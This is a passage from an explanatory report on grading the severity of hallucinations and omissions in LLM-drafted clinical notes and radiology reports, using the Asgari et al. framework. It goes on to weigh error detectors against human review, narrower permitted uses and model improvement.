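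### Grading errors by severity

A developer can avoid much of this ambiguity by defining severity before the test. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for software that turns doctor-patient conversations into notes. All its authors worked for Tortus AI, which develops such software.

Two doctors compare every sentence of a note with the transcript and mark anything the transcript doesn't support. They also look for relevant information the note leaves out. An error is "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settles disagreements. The team then rates each major error by its likelihood and its possible harm, from a brief upset for one patient to the death of several. After changing the software, the team repeats the process and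 compares the results.

Asgari and colleagues tested 18 versions of the process, producing 450 notes, mostly with GPT-4. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those were major. The notes also omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions were major.

The researchers emphasize that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% versus 17%). But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 of the 370 major errors, or 77%. Even a perfect hallucination detector would have left those errors in place.

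Doctors using a similar tool on real records also reported missing information more often than hallucinations, according to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. But a single hallucinated word can be serious. In one summary, the tool described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when the record called it "moderate", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

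The table compares four of the versions that Asgari and colleagues tested, with 25 notes each.

| Version | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Facts extracted before writing the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Revised structured prompt | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Revised prompt with fixed fields for health records | 2 | 0 | 54 |

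Extracting the facts first made every kind of error more common, and the team rejected it. A release decision should not depend on hallucinations alone. A developer who ranked the versions in the last two rows by major hallucinations would choose the one with 11 major errors over the one with two.

The procedure is more convincing than the results. Even if a version has no major omissions in 25 notes, up to about 9% of all its notes could contain one, at 90% confidence. The team also reused the same consultations while improving its prompts, so the best versions may do worse on new ones. A final test on many more notes from new consultations would address both problems.

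A hospital could apply the same method to drafted X-ray reports, with radiologists comparing each sentence with the scan. Comparing the draft with the signed report instead would be inadequate, since radiologists in Kontogeorgis and colleagues' study rejected nearly a third of the original reports. The review need not be prohibitively expensive. Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 per note, so reviewing all 450 notes twice would cost about £4,500, not counting senior staff. Radiologists would probably charge more.

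When doctors wrote notes from the transcripts, their notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the software's but fewer omissions. A hospital might reasonably accept software that makes no more major errors than its staff, but it should not rely on average severity. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but a low average does not rule out an occasional dangerous error.

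### Detection or another safeguard?

Improving the model prevents errors, including omissions, before anyone has to find them. In the earlier hospital example, where the model hallucinates in 5% of drafts, a detector with 80% sensitivity leaves at least 10 errors per 1,000 drafts. Without the detector, the model's error rate would have to fall to 1% to match that. Halving the error rate and keeping the detector would leave five errors, or somewhat more if the detector, like OmniDetect, catches a smaller share of a better model's errors. Evidence that the model has improved should come from new cases in the intended setting and include omissions, because a change meant to improve the model can make it worse.

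Narrowing the permitted uses is most attractive where errors are dangerous and hard to detect. A photo app could describe clothes and furniture but decline to read medication doses, and connect the user to a human volunteer instead. Innolitics gives a medical example, UpDoc, whose software the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines what the system does. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way", whereas Innolitics gives a specific clearance number for UpDoc. They could both be right, since a cleared product need not be on sale.

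The limit has to work in practice. OpenAI warned against using Whisper in high-risk settings, but thousands of clinicians used a tool built on it. An app that declines questions about medicine has to recognize the medicine first. The developer would need to test how often forbidden requests get through, how often the app refuses harmless ones, and what users do after a refusal, because a blind user who turns to a less accurate app is no safer.

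Full human review can catch both invented and missing findings, including those for which a detector has no signal. It is the best starting point for a hospital whose radiologists already read every scan. But requiring a signature does not guarantee a careful check. The hospital needs to know how many major errors its radiologists catch at their normal pace, and whether checking a draft takes less time than writing a report. It can test the error rate by planting errors in drafts.

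The case for using a detector is strongest when people cannot check every output, errors are uncommon, and the detector can use evidence that the model missed or misread. For example, a text-recognition tool can compare the dose in an answer with the dose on the label. A detector can also direct reviewers' attention when they check every output, and its misses then do less harm as long as reviewers keep checking what it does not flag.

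Using a detector to replace part of that review requires stronger evidence. A hospital that wanted to release unflagged drafts without a radiologist's review would need to know the rate of major errors in those drafts, including omissions. For a limit of one in 1,000, it would again need to check about 2,300 of them without finding a major error, and repeat the test whenever the model, the detector or the mix of patients changed.
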